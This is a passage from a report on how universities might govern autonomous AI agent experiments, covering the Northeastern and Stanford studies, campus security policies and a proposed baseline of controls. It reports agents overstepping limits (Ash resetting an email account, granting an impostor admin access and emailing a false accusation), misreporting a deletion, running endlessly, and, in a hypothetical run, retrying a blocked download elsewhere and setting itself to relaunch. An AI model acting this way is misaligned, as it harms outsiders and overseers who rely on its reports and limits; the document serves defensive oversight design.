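In the agents' most destructive mistake, one called Ash wiped its local email set-up while trying to delete a single message. A researcher who was not Ash's owner had emailed it a fictional password, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, and asked her to confirm. She did, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the set-up by hand.

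Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The confirmation step had also failed, because Ash asked the person who wanted the deletion instead of the owner, who would lose the account. A rule that requires human approval should therefore specify who must give it.

In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages, without saying when to stop. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and began designing a system for coordinating agents. Flux also set up a recurring task to check for new messages indefinitely.

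In the most worrying case for people outside the experiment, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in a channel where it could already identify the researcher's account. But in a new private channel, it accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

Another researcher later used this trick to report an invented emergency and asked Ash to spread an accusation against a named person as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes participants were asking about the message. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but the site had temporarily suspended its account for an unrelated reason. This happened after the official two-week period, when Ash was still running with access to its contacts.

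The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, so their results don't measure how often agents fail in normal use. Some agents also resisted pressure. For example, one refused to forge an email's sender address, and another would not alter stored messages directly.

### Who could stop the Northeastern agents

Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its machine. The owner could change or revoke the agent's permissions, or shut it down. Shapira and colleagues do not describe a dedicated observer or anyone outside the group who could end a run.

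An owner once took Flux offline, believing that it was stuck in an endless exchange with another agent. In fact, a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to keep them going. The owner had overreacted, but stopping what looked like a runaway process was worth an unnecessary interruption.

Asking an agent to stop was less reliable. During one argument, Ash wrote more than a dozen times that it was finished responding, but it still replied whenever someone new wrote to it. An impostor could also have told it to continue. The owner's control of the virtual machine was a better emergency stop than a chat message because it did not depend on Ash identifying people correctly.

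Shapira and colleagues do not mention an IRB or any other institutional review. In their ethics statement, they discuss the concentration of power over AI in governments and companies, not the supervision of this experiment. Northeastern University does not name a reviewing office in its account either. An office may still have approved the study or decided that it did not need approval, and the researchers may have left this out.

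If there was a review, other groups could use its questions. The twenty researchers volunteered, but Ash also published a document naming six people in the laboratory without their consent. An IRB might have asked who could receive the agents' messages and what the agents could publish about those people. A security review of the virtual machines might not raise either question.

### What each arrangement would have caught

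| | Stanford-led study | Northeastern study |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agents ran | Machines in Google's cloud, set up by the university | Machines at Fly.io |
| What they could affect | About 8,000 hosts on a live university network | Their own machines and accounts, plus people they could contact online |
| Who watched | A researcher and an IT employee during the tests | Owners and participants; no continuous observer described |
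| Who could stop an agent | The research team's observer, in three ways | Its owner |
| Review described | IRB approval and cooperation with IT staff | None mentioned |

Stanford's observers would have had a good chance of preventing Ash's email reset, because permanent deletion was on their list of unsafe actions and Ash described its plan and waited for confirmation before acting. The IT employee watching the network would probably have seen nothing unusual, because an agent can change files on its own machine without generating suspicious traffic.

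However, if the researchers had prevented the reset, they would not have learned whether Ash would go through with it. A study of how agents fail has to let some failures happen. It makes sense to confine them to disposable accounts and to intervene when other people or systems could be harmed. By that standard, losing a test mailbox was acceptable, but sending an accusation to a list of contacts was much harder to justify without being sure that everyone on it had agreed to take part.

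An observer might not have stopped that email in time either. An agent can message dozens of people in less than the few seconds a person needs to read and understand a command. Restricting the account to a list of participants would have stopped it even if nobody was watching.

The nine-day conversation used only about 280 tokens an hour on average (60,000 tokens ÷ 216 hours), far too few to cause a noticeable load or trigger a typical spending limit. Someone reading the messages would probably have noticed the problem on the first day, but a fixed end time would have stopped the conversation without anyone watching.

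If the Stanford agents had run under Northeastern's arrangement, an owner could still have shut them down. But if an agent had started testing another organisation's computers at three in the morning, the owner might have been asleep, and the other organisation could easily have been the first to notice, as Hugging Face was in July 2026.

Both experiments also showed why an observer can't rely on the agent's own reports. At Northeastern, Ash claimed to have deleted an email that was still on the provider's server, and the owner discovered it by opening the mailbox. At Stanford, ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the website had sent it back to the login page. The IT employee there could compare the agent's claims with the network's logs.

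Neither arrangement was designed to control what the agents sent to the companies running their models. Fred Hutch excludes most commercial coding agents because of such transfers. An observer watching for out-of-scope activity would have taken a transfer for the agent's normal work. Lin and colleagues told the agents not to expose university data publicly, but do not discuss what the model companies could store or use.

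### Which office would have known

The university's IT department knew about the Stanford-led study beforehand because its staff trained the observers, handled alerts and helped fix the flaws. ZMap's creators had likewise warned their network administrators before scanning the internet. The IRB knew about the human participants, but an EHS office would have had no obvious reason to hear about the study.

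It is unclear whether any office at Northeastern knew about the agents. They ran on Fly.io's machines and used outside services for chat and email, so their activity would not normally have appeared in campus network logs. University staff might have seen researchers connecting to these services, but that would have looked much like ordinary web use. However, the agents emailed university addresses, so the information security office might first have heard about them from someone who reported a strange message.

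Using Fly.io protected the researchers' own devices. Northeastern University emphasises that the virtual machines were not connected to anyone's personal computer or email. If an agent had damaged its machine, the researchers would not have lost their own work. But the separation also made it harder for the university to notice the experiment and, as with any privately rented machine, to stop it.

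A university therefore can't rely on network monitoring to find such experiments. It has to require researchers to report them, or learn about them through an existing process, such as an ethics application or a request to pay for cloud computing. An experiment with no human participants may not require an ethics application, and a researcher may pay for a small virtual machine personally instead of requesting funds.

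### What continuous observation costs

Lin and colleagues do not report how many hours their observers worked. With one researcher and one IT employee watching throughout, a 16-hour run would take about 32 hours of staff time, or four eight-hour working days. The two main ARTEMIS runs would have taken about 64 hours.

The team also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, testing five levels of hint for each flaw for up to two hours per level. This could have added 40 hours of running time and 80 hours of observation, bringing the total to as much as 144 hours, not counting training or the other agents. The figure may be lower if one person watched several trials at once, or if the IT employee did other work while monitoring the logs.

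This changes the study's cost comparison. Lin and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-5 version at $18.21 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional penetration tester. The lower figure covers only payments to the model company. If two observers each cost w dollars an hour, the agent and the professional cost the same when

18.21 + 2w = 60

which gives w ≈ $20.90. If each observer costs the university more than that, the supervised agent is more expensive per hour. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, since IT staff may have to watch a human tester as well. But a PI who budgets only for the model will badly underestimate the cost of a supervised run.

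Watching Northeastern's agents continuously would have taken far more staff time. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so keeping one observer on duty at all times would have required more than eight 40-hour working weeks. Much of that time would have been wasted, because the agents mostly waited for people to write to them. The long idle periods would also have made it harder for observers to notice an important message.

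The group could have turned the agents off when nobody was available to watch. Running them only for ten eight-hour working days would have required 80 hours of observation instead of 336. That would have been enough for most of the tests, including the email reset, but the researchers could not have studied how agents behave when they run continuously for days. Bau Lab describes its agents as running whether or not anyone is talking to them, which was part of what made them interesting.

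A daily check would take even less staff time. The University College Dublin researchers spent one or two hours a day monitoring their agent during active phases, which would total 14 to 28 hours over two weeks. Staff doing similar checks at Northeastern would probably have found the endless conversation within a day, but they would have discovered the mailbox deletion only after it happened and the emailed accusation only after it had reached its recipients.

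For a permanent service that runs agents day and night, keeping one observer on watch would take 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. Few universities would pay for that to supervise ordinary research. They are more likely to have software alert a person on call, who then decides what to do. OpenAI's on-call staff received such an alert in June 2026 and let the evaluation continue. A university using this system should give the person on call a written list of unsafe actions, like Stanford's, and a clear instruction to stop the run before investigating.

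## Who can make, apply and enforce the rules

A university that wants researchers to report their agent experiments needs someone with the power to require it. That person may not be able to stop an agent at three in the morning, or to discipline a professor who ignored the rule. Four powers are involved:

- adopting a rule
- approving a particular experiment before it starts
- stopping an experiment that looks dangerous
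- penalising someone who broke the rule

Universities tend to let a single official stop dangerous work at once, but leave penalties to a slower process. If a security officer had to prove misconduct before disconnecting a server, an agent could keep copying files during the investigation. Penalties take longer because few people would think it fair to dismiss a professor over one network alert.

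### How authority passes from the board to an office

At most American universities, a governing board has the legal authority to run the institution and delegates much of it to the president. The president delegates to vice presidents, who delegate to the offices below them. At Carnegie Mellon University, for example, the president has ultimate authority for compliance with safety standards and has authorised the environmental health and safety (EHS) office and its director to coordinate the work.

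Universities make rules at different levels of authority. Connecticut State Colleges & Universities' *CSCU Information Security Policy* comes from the governing board. Under Radford University's *Security Standard* (2024), the chief information officer, who runs the university's computing services, has designated a chief information security officer to write and enforce the standard.

An office can usually revise its own standard faster than a board or president can change a policy, but it can't use the standard to give itself new powers. For example, a CISO might add a requirement to log what agents do, but only someone more senior could tie a professor's pay rise to those logs.

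The people who write safety rules and the professors who must follow them often have different bosses. Stanford University's *Health and Safety* describes an academic line that runs from the PI through the department chair, the dean and the Dean of Research to the provost, and a separate administrative line that runs through managers, directors and vice presidents. The president has final responsibility for safety policy. An office in the administrative line may need help from someone in the academic line to make a professor act, as Texas Tech's inspectors did in 2010.

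### Two recent policies: Oregon and Anchorage

The University of Oregon's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on 29 June, after an internal review and the president's approval. The CISO's office is responsible for it. Security staff have a large say in what the policy means, because the information security office also handles requests for exceptions and keeps a catalogue of findings on what counts as acceptable use, which users must consult.

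Suppose an Oregon professor wants an agent to look for weak passwords on the department's servers. The professor first needs the information security office's express permission, because the policy forbids anyone to search for security flaws in university systems without it. If the agent goes beyond what the office approved, security staff can block the machine or disable the account. If the professor never asked for permission, university policies and any union agreement determine the penalty, which can include dismissal. A student who did the same could go before the student conduct office instead.

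The same professor could have an agent train models overnight without asking anyone. The policy defines artificial intelligence and large language models, but only one of its examples of misuse mentions AI tools. That example concerns people who use an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot to find data they have no good reason to see.

Several of Oregon's prohibitions also depend on intent. For instance, they cover "deliberate actions" that disrupt the university, which may not include a mistake an agent made while its user was asleep. But users may still be responsible for whatever happens with the accounts and machines assigned to them. Under the policy, unintended minor violations will typically lead to a warning or advice about training, which seems a sensible response to a first mistake with an agent.

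University of Alaska Anchorage's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standard* (2025) gives more of the decisions to one person. The university's IT department keeps a list of prohibited AI tools, and the chief information officer approves every addition or removal. Nobody may use a listed tool with the university's data, accounts, systems or network, although other products based on the same model remain available.

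The chief information officer is also the standard's author and owner, which makes it easier to keep up with new software. The standard took effect in November 2025 and had been revised to cover agents by mid-January 2026. If a user authorises an AI tool that the university has not approved, the tool's actions now count as the user's own. Colorado State's rules left open whether an agent is the user's tool or more like another person on the account. The revision settles this question, but only for unapproved tools, and the standard has no procedure for approving an experiment.

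### Who can stop the work

Stony Brook University's *Environmental Health & Safety Policy* explicitly authorizes the EHS office to "Stop Work" when an operation immediately endangers life, health or property. At Texas Woman's University, the EHS director can also close an activity that seriously violates laws or regulations. Read literally, that power could cover running an agent that breaks into someone else's computer, although the director would probably hesitate to use it that way.

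The University of Michigan also lets any student or visitor suspend their own work over a safety or environmental concern, provided they report it immediately to the dean, director or department head. A similar rule for agents would let a student pause an overnight run without first persuading the PI that something was wrong. The university's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2026), on the research office's website, covers suspending work and stopping work separately, and sets out responsibilities for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers, laboratory directors and department chairs.

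The University of Connecticut (UConn) has one of the clearest rules for research servers. Its *Acceptable Use, Information Technology* (2026) lets the CISO or the chief information officer revoke a person's or a system's access "at any time" to protect the university's IT resources, which include computers that support research. The University of Arizona's *Network Server and Transmission Security Policy* lets the CISO disconnect individuals or whole units, but only when an urgent situation requires immediate action.

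UConn's wording is better suited to an agent that is behaving strangely but has not yet done any harm. It could also be more unfair, because the policy sets no time limit on the loss of access and describes no appeal. A doctoral student who loses access for two months has in effect been punished, even if nobody has found them at fault.

UConn also prohibits software for offensive hacking "without appropriate approval and containment controls". The exception is evidently meant for researchers who sometimes need such software, but the policy does not specify who gives the approval or what containment is sufficient. A student who wanted to repeat the Stanford-led penetration test at UConn would have to ask about both.

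### The University of California's security mandate

The leaders of the University of California (UC) imposed a technical rule on research computers. UC's president, Michael Drake, announced it in a letter of 26 February 2024 to the chancellors who run its campuses, and gave them until 28 May 2025 to meet six requirements (University of California, 2024). He acted at the behest of the Board of Regents, UC's governing board, according to the *Meeting Minutes* (2025) of UCACC, a faculty committee on computing.

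Two requirements affected research computers most. Campuses had to identify and track every device on their networks and fix its security weaknesses. They also had to install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on every computer covered by a systemwide standard. EDR software watches a computer for signs of attack and lets security staff respond remotely. The mandate applied to faculty and to departments that ran their own computers.

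Campuses differed on which devices needed security software. UC Davis' *Cybersecurity Mandate 2025* required EDR on laptops, desktops and servers that the campus had bought or managed and that connected to its network or main systems. UC Riverside (2025) required its security tools on "all devices intended for university work". A laptop that a professor bought personally and used for research might therefore have been exempt at Davis but not at Riverside. UC San Diego's *SPS Policy on Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) and Vulnerability Assessment Scanning*, which covers the physical sciences, requires protection on data-processing workstations and on instruments that vendors still support. It also explains how to request an exception.

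Drake's letter also announced penalties. A campus that missed any of the requirements would pay 15% more for its cyber insurance. A unit would pay up to $500,000 towards the cost of a security incident that its noncompliance caused. The head of a noncompliant unit would need the chancellor's approval for a merit pay rise.

Faculty objected early, partly because of the process. UC faculty take part in running the university through the Academic Senate. Members of its computing committee learned of the letter weeks later, through rumours that had started with IT staff. Steintrager (2024) sent Drake the committee's detailed complaints, which the Senate's executive council had endorsed, in *Information Security Investment Plans*.

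The committee complained that UC's security policy could be read to count any professor with an outside grant as the head of a unit, so a PI might need the chancellor's approval for a pay rise because of an unprotected laboratory computer. The committee also objected to punishing department chairs, many of whom have little practical control over their colleagues. It asked what would happen to old computers that run scientific instruments, to research clusters, and to sandboxes used for developing research software.

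Drake (2025) answered nine months later, in March 2025, and limited the definition of a unit head to deans, vice chancellors and people of similar rank who control a budget. He also promised the Senate "full and meaningful consultation" on important security measures, but the requirements stayed in place.

Opposition grew as the deadline arrived. On 29 May 2025, the UC Riverside Academic Senate (2025) objected that the tools could disrupt research and that the administration had bypassed the normal consultation. Two weeks later, the systemwide Senate's assembly voted 27 to 6, with 14 abstentions, to demand that UC immediately suspend Trellix, its EDR product, on faculty and researchers' computers (Cheung, 2025, *Assembly Resolution on Use of Trellix and Similar Monitoring Software*). In the resolution, the assembly warned that the software could upload or alter files without consent and that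 government agencies might obtain the data. Faculty had been objecting for more than a year, according to UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2025). More than 1,000 people signed a petition against EDR, according to *Pause Trellix and Form a Working Group to Explore Cybersecurity Solutions* (CUCFA, 2025), a letter from UC's faculty associations.

The University of California's *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) FAQs* support some of these concerns. They state that the software does not track browsing history, but also list browser history among the evidence that security staff may gather when they investigate an alert. Staff can delete files remotely, but only after a person has reviewed the case. The software typically captures about ten minutes of activity around an alert, which could help someone investigate an agent's attack on another computer but would not replace a log of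 the whole night's run.

The resolution did not stop the rollout. Williams (2025), UC's chief information officer, replied in July that the president remained committed to full implementation. In October, the AAUP (2025), a professors' association, complained that the university had not followed the resolution. That month, the Senate's chair acknowledged that the Senate advises on IT decisions but doesn't control them.

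By then, campus IT leaders were reporting more than 90% compliance with the cybersecurity requirements. The University of California annual report *UC's Digital Impact Engine* (2025) later stated that EDR was on 100% of the computers covered by the mandate. Neither its account of the mandate nor the computing committee's minutes from October and December 2025 mentions penalties. In October, UCLA's representative told the committee that administrators considered UCLA the least compliant campus. There is no confirmation that UCLA or any other campus paid the higher premium, or that any dean had trouble getting a pay rise.

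In December 2025 UCACC heard that Drake's successor, James Milliken, had paused systemwide communications about EDR while he coordinated a response to faculty concerns. UCACC's minutes for that month also record the choice of new suppliers. By April 2026 every campus had a way to request an exception, according to UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). A committee or an individual weighs the risk in each case.

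UC then changed products but kept the monitoring. In July, UC Systemwide Procurement's *CrowdStrike* (2026) announced an agreement with a new EDR supplier. It lists negotiators from procurement, security, risk, privacy and law, and identifies none of them as faculty. In February, the computing committee's chair had told UCACC that he would keep pressing for more consultation on the contracts.

UC's leaders thus imposed a rule on professors whose representatives had voted against it. Agent rules would be harder to impose this way, because security staff can check remotely whether a computer has EDR installed but can't easily tell whether a student tested a sandbox properly or just ticked a box. A university would depend more on researchers' cooperation, and UC Santa Cruz's experience suggests how to get it. Its representative reported in October 2025 that the rollout there had gone relatively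 smoothly, with faculty involved from the beginning and exceptions for those who needed them. This is one committee member's impression, but it fits the complaints from campuses where faculty felt excluded.

The criteria for exceptions also have to be ready when a rule takes effect. At the University of Colorado Boulder, a faculty working group found that the IT office had still not defined them for a security standard published in July 2022. The university wanted every computer it owned to comply by October 2025. Without the criteria, a PI with an unusual machine could not have known whether to replace it, disconnect it or wait.

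### Eight roles and four powers

A typical American university divides the powers roughly as follows. "Varies" marks the powers that differ most from one university to another.

| Role | Adopt a rule | Approve an experiment | Stop it | Penalise a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Approves major policies; the board sometimes does | Rarely | Usually through other officials | Varies: may decide serious cases |
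| Vice president for research | Research policies (varies) | Varies: often through a committee | Varies | Can restrict research; other penalties vary |
| Provost | Academic policies (varies) | Rarely | Varies: usually through deans | Influences faculty evaluation and discipline |
| CISO | Writes standards; sometimes drafts policy | Security tests and exceptions (varies) | Yes, on university systems | Refers cases to others |
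| Research computing director | Cluster rules | Varies: usually approves accounts, not experiments | Yes, on the cluster | Can suspend accounts |
| EHS director | Safety procedures | Varies by hazard | Often, for physical danger | Varies: usually refers cases to others |
| Department chair | Department rules (varies) | Varies | Varies | Can raise problems in evaluations; otherwise varies |
| PI | Rules for the group | Yes, unless someone else must agree | Yes, for the group's own work | Can limit a student's work; formal discipline goes elsewhere |

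Of the people in the table, only the PI is likely to know about every agent experiment in the group. The PI also usually decides whether to start one, unless a rule requires someone else's agreement. Most of the others can act only after they hear about an experiment.

### Which office should lead

#### The vice president for research

The vice president for research can make rules that apply to a project wherever it runs. If a PI moves an agent from a campus server to a rented machine, the work is still university research, and the PI still answers to the university for it. The research office can also connect safety rules to the grants and internal funds that PIs depend on.

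But this official is also responsible for helping research grow. A vice president who has spent a year helping a professor win a large grant may find it hard to refuse the professor's riskiest experiment. Stanford has dealt with a similar conflict in biology. Under its *Charge to the Administrative Panel on Biosafety* (2024), the Vice Provost and Dean of Research appoints the panel that reviews work with dangerous organisms, and the panel reports to that official. But no Stanford official, including the dean, may approve a project that the panel has not approved, or put undue pressure on the panel to change its mind.

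The research office would also need technical help. At UC San Francisco, the associate chief information officer for research reports to both the vice chancellor for research and the chief information officer. Someone in that position could explain a PI's experiment to security staff and relay their concerns to the PI.

#### The CISO

The CISO is well placed to act because security staff already watch the network, investigate alerts and cut off machines. A university could therefore give them responsibility for agents without creating a new emergency service. The CISO can also write technical standards quickly, as the chief information officer at Anchorage did.

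A CISO's authority is mostly limited to the university's own systems, so it would not have covered the Northeastern agents, which ran on rented machines. A CISO could forbid researchers to use outside machines, but would have trouble finding out who had ignored the ban. UC's experience also suggests that professors may resist a security office that makes decisions about research without them.

#### A joint committee

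A committee of researchers, security staff and safety officers could judge an experiment better than any one office. Professors might also accept a refusal more readily from people who understand their work. The committee could include outsiders too. Stanford's biosafety panel has faculty, staff, a student and two local residents with no other connection to the university.

Committees are slow, however, and when something goes wrong each member can assume another was dealing with it. Stanford reduces the delay by exempting the least dangerous work from the panel's review and letting a single member approve certain kinds of project. In an emergency, the panel or the biosafety officer can suspend work with serious or continuing violations. The panel's approvals last up to three years for moderately dangerous work and one year for more dangerous work. Three years would be too long for an agent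 experiment, because the model might change several times in that time.

A committee also needs the power to refuse an experiment. UC Riverside has formed a council of faculty and administrators to discuss AI in research and teaching, including possible policies, and to report annually to the Academic Senate (UC Riverside Academic Senate, 2026). Its work may lead to better policies, but a council that only discusses and reports doesn't have that power. Faculty at UCLA have complained that administrative committees treat inviting one professor as consultation.

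#### A division of the work

The vice president for research is the best choice to lead at most universities. The research office is better placed than the technical offices to require a PI to plan, test and report an experiment beforehand, and those duties would still apply when the agent ran on someone else's computer.

The vice president should not hold all four powers. A committee should decide on the riskiest experiments, and its refusals should be final, as at Stanford. The CISO should be able to stop a run without asking the research office, and existing disciplinary procedures should apply to people who break the rules. A small university where nearly all agents run on one campus cluster could reasonably choose the CISO instead of the vice president, because the people who enforce the rules would already control the machines.

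## A baseline assembled from the cases, and a test of it

The cases contain eight controls that a university could apply to agent experiments. Each was in place in at least one group or office, and another case shows why it matters.

| Control | A case that had it | A case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Oregon registers its more powerful lasers | It is unclear whether any office at Northeastern knew about the OpenClaw agents |
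| A named responsible person | Laser safety officers | Anthropic and its evaluation partner misunderstood each other about internet access |
| Separate, limited credentials | Helsinki requires them for approved OpenClaw research | OpenClaw often works with its owner's access |
| Restricted network access | DETERLab's firewall blocked unlisted addresses | The same Anthropic tests, which had an open connection |
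| Limits on time and spending | Purdue's scheduler ends jobs at their time limit | Two Northeastern agents exchanged messages for at least nine days |
| Logs the agent can't alter | An IT employee watched network logs in the Stanford-led test | Ash claimed to have deleted an email that was still on the server |
| A tested way to stop | DETERLab's staff could end an experiment from outside it | Nobody used the Toronto system's emergency stop during its campaign |
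| Incident and near-miss reporting | Texas Tech now has a reporting system | In 2010 only the research groups knew about the 30-gram near miss |

No case clearly combined all eight. The Stanford-led penetration test probably came closest, but it seems to have had no firewall confining the agents to the permitted subnets.

### Eight rules for every experiment

A university could turn these controls into baseline rules for any research in which an agent works without a person approving each action. The version below is assembled from the cases and is not an existing standard.

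Researchers would register each experiment before the first run. The entry would list the experiment's purpose, the model and version, the machine, the accounts and keys, the permitted network addresses and the finishing time. Without registration, the university may first learn about an agent from someone the agent has harmed. The vice president for research can require registration wherever the agent runs, and the offices that issue accounts can refuse them to unregistered agents. Some universities could build on an existing review. The University of Kansas, for example, expects custom agents built for internal use to go through IT review before deployment.

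Each entry would name one person responsible for the run and a deputy who can stop it when that person is asleep. Otherwise, a PI, a student and a contractor may each assume someone else has checked the set-up. The PI would usually be the person responsible, because the research office has more influence over a PI than over a student. The office can enforce the rule by rejecting entries that name no deputy.

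The agent would have its own account and keys, limited to what the experiment needs. An agent that uses a student's login can reach everything the student can, and staff may be unable to tell whether the agent or the student deleted a file. The University of Arizona also forbids researchers to put passwords, private login keys or access tokens directly into prompts. The CISO can issue and revoke university credentials, but the PI has to create the limited key on a privately rented machine.

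A firewall outside the agent's control would block every address not on the registered list and limit the rate of requests to those on it. This protects outsiders from password guessing and from rapid downloading that could take down a museum's website. The CISO can enforce these limits on the campus network, and research computing can enforce them on a cluster. Neither controls a PI's own cloud account, so the research office would have to ask for evidence of that account's settings.

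The baseline would also require a control outside the agent that ends the run at a fixed time and cuts off its spending at a fixed sum. A warning email would not be enough, because the agent keeps spending until someone reads it. This rule mostly addresses ordinary failures, such as an endless conversation or a job that uses up the group's computing allocation. Research computing staff can set time limits through the scheduler, and the department's finance staff can refuse to pay for any cloud account that has no spending cap.

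A separate machine would record the agent's commands, its network connections and the requests the firewall blocked. The agent must not be able to change these records, since its account of what it did may be wrong. One reason the University of Arizona gives for its policy is that an agent's behaviour is difficult to reconstruct after an incident. The CISO's staff can set up the logging and check that it works.

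Before the first real run, and without the researcher's help, the deputy would have to stop a trial run, revoke its keys, and shut down any jobs or machines it has started. Research computing can require this test on a cluster, the CISO on other university machines, and EHS wherever an agent controls equipment.

Researchers would report every attempt to cross a registered limit, even if the controls worked and nothing was lost, so that other groups could learn from it. One person in the research office should receive the reports, be required to answer them, and pass intrusions to the CISO and injuries to EHS. USC CARC also asks users to report when its checks block legitimate work. A university should collect such reports too, because researchers will look for ways around a rule that keeps stopping harmless work.

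### Three tiers based on access

All eight rules would apply to every experiment, but approval and supervision should depend on what the agent can reach.

| Tier | What the agent can reach | Who approves | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One isolated machine with copies of data | PI | Automatic limits, and a person who reads the logs daily |
| 2 | Shared university systems, such as a cluster, shared storage or university accounts | PI, and research computing or the CISO's office | Automatic alerts to a person on call |
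| 3 | Outside systems, or equipment that could injure someone | PI and a committee or its designated member, plus EHS for equipment | A live observer, or hardware that makes the equipment safe without one |

An agent that uses a commercial model has to contact the company's servers. If that alone counted as reaching an outside system, most agent experiments would fall in Tier 3 and the committee would spend its time on harmless ones. An experiment could stay in Tier 1 if the researcher has turned off the provider's web search and all the agent's traffic must pass through a gateway, a separate computer that allows only the connection to the model. Downloading listed software packages from a copy the university keeps could count as Tier 2. This exception would matter because most agent users at Harvard had fetched something from outside.

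Access is a good starting point because it limits the damage an agent can do directly. But an access tier describes only what the agent is supposed to reach, and a more capable model may get past barriers that stopped an earlier one, as discussed in the comparison with lasers.

Even a small chance of escape adds up over many runs. If p is the chance that an agent gets out of its sandbox in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is

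1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 10% if p is 0.1% and about 63% if p is 1%. Nobody knows p for a particular model and sandbox, so these figures only illustrate why a model upgrade could matter even if the permissions stay the same.

A university also can't treat a model's capability as evidence of safety, because models in the simulated robot tests often identified a hazard and went ahead anyway.

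The simplest solution is to let the choice of model raise an experiment's tier but never lower it. An experiment would go up one tier if the researcher had removed the model's usual safeguards, or if the model was much more capable than any the sandbox had already held. After several runs without an escape attempt, the experiment could return to its original tier. The CISO's office could keep a list that groups models roughly by their published results on hacking tests. People could dispute the groups, but a PI would know before planning an experiment which models need a second review.

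### A 72-hour weekend run

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether an agent can improve its own research methods. The agent will rewrite its code and train small language models from 6 p.m. Friday to 6 p.m. Monday. Neither Arizona's cluster rules nor USC's would let the agent submit its training jobs unattended, so the student uses the group's workstation, which has one graphics processor.

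Each training run takes five minutes, as in autoresearch, so the workstation can complete at most 864 in 72 hours. If the agent saves 500 megabytes per run, it will need 432 gigabytes, so the student gives it a 500-gigabyte disk quota. The agent's account has no administrator rights and can read a copy of some public training text. Its only key, for a commercial model, expires at six on Monday and has a $400 spending limit, or about 46 cents per run.

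The student has to decide which code the agent may rewrite. If the agent's own program tracked hours and spending, an edit meant to speed it up could remove both checks. The timer, spending cap, firewall and logs therefore sit on a small second computer, which acts as the gateway. The agent can change its instructions, tools and training scripts, but it has no account on the gateway.

The experiment would belong in Tier 1 based on access alone, but the group has used its sandbox only with older models, and the student wants to use a much more capable one. That moves it to Tier 2, so both the PI and someone from the CISO's office have to approve it.

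#### Approval

The student registers the experiment on Tuesday and names a postdoctoral researcher as deputy. On Wednesday, the security reviewer asks the student to try three things from the agent's account: opening an unlisted website, connecting to another computer in the department, and editing the log. The student can't open the website or edit the log, but can connect to the department's file server. The firewall blocks the internet but not the local network, which the student hadn't considered when describing the machine as isolated.

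The student corrects the rule and repeats the tests on Thursday. The deputy then follows the written instructions to end a trial run. The reviewer approves one weekend with this model and these limits. Within the limits, the agent can change its code any number of times without a new approval.

#### Operation and an unexpected request

The student watches the first hour on Friday and reads the logs on Saturday morning and evening. At 3:10 on Sunday morning, the agent rewrites its data-loading code to use a compression library that is not on the workstation. It tries to download the library, but the firewall blocks the download. The agent then tries another site that hosts a copy.

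One refused request could be an ordinary mistake, but trying a second address suggests the agent is looking for a way around the firewall. The gateway therefore suspends the model connection, pauses the training and alerts the deputy. The deputy must leave the run paused until two people have read the log, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions in the middle of the night.

At nine, the student and deputy find that the agent had a plausible reason for the request. Adding the download site to the list would let the agent install other packages and would need the reviewer's agreement. Instead, the student downloads the library on another computer, checks that it is the genuine version and copies it over. The agent resumes at ten past nine. The six-hour pause has prevented up to 72 experiments, about 8% of the maximum.

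The student reports a near miss. Nothing left the workstation, but other groups would benefit from knowing that this model tries alternative sites after a refusal.

#### Shutdown

At six on Monday, the gateway revokes the key and cuts the connection, and the workstation ends every process under the agent's account. The student then looks for anything that could start again. On Saturday, the agent had created a scheduled task to relaunch itself after a crash. If the student had only closed the program, the task would have reopened it, but the agent would not have had a working key.

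The student saves the logs, the final code and the models, then wipes the sandbox. A person has to read the changes before anyone uses the agent's code in another run. The form, tests, log checks, Sunday's pause and the shutdown take about ten person-hours, compared with 144 if two people had watched throughout.

### The federal practices of October 2026

The closest official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 16 October 2026 together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It calls AI "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires US agencies to use. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.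 The weekend run is long and lightly supervised, but the agencies were mostly thinking of companies with unreleased models.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the practices, including minimum access, a strict list of network addresses behind a monitored gateway, logs that agents can't interfere with and a quick way to end a run. The agencies also want organisations to report near misses voluntarily. This supports much of the baseline, but the article doesn't mention caps on running time or spending, which probably matter more to a student than to a company with its own data centre.

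Some of the agencies' recommendations would improve the eight rules. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. In the weekend experiment, the workstation should stop the agent if the gateway crashes. Operators should also check the logs, firewall and shutdown mechanism before restarting an agent after an incident. The student could do a short version of this check on Sunday morning by trying an unlisted address again before the agent resumes.

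The baseline's reporting rule covers only people on campus, so it should also require the university to notify outsiders whose systems an agent has entered. It would also be useful to add a canary, which is a decoy, such as a file of false passwords, that no legitimate task would open. If the agent opens it, the monitoring software alerts someone.

The agencies also warn about unmonitored models. If the student's agent began taking advice from a model it had trained, those exchanges would not pass through the gateway. A model trained for five minutes is unlikely to give useful advice, but a longer project should keep a record of any such exchanges.

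A university should define incidents more broadly than NIST, NSA and CISA do. The agencies define a control incident as a significant action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an adversary told it to take. The false accusation that Ash emailed for an impostor would probably not count, because the impostor told Ash to send it. That distinction would matter little to the person who received the accusation, so a university should collect reports of incidents whether or not an adversary instructed the agent.

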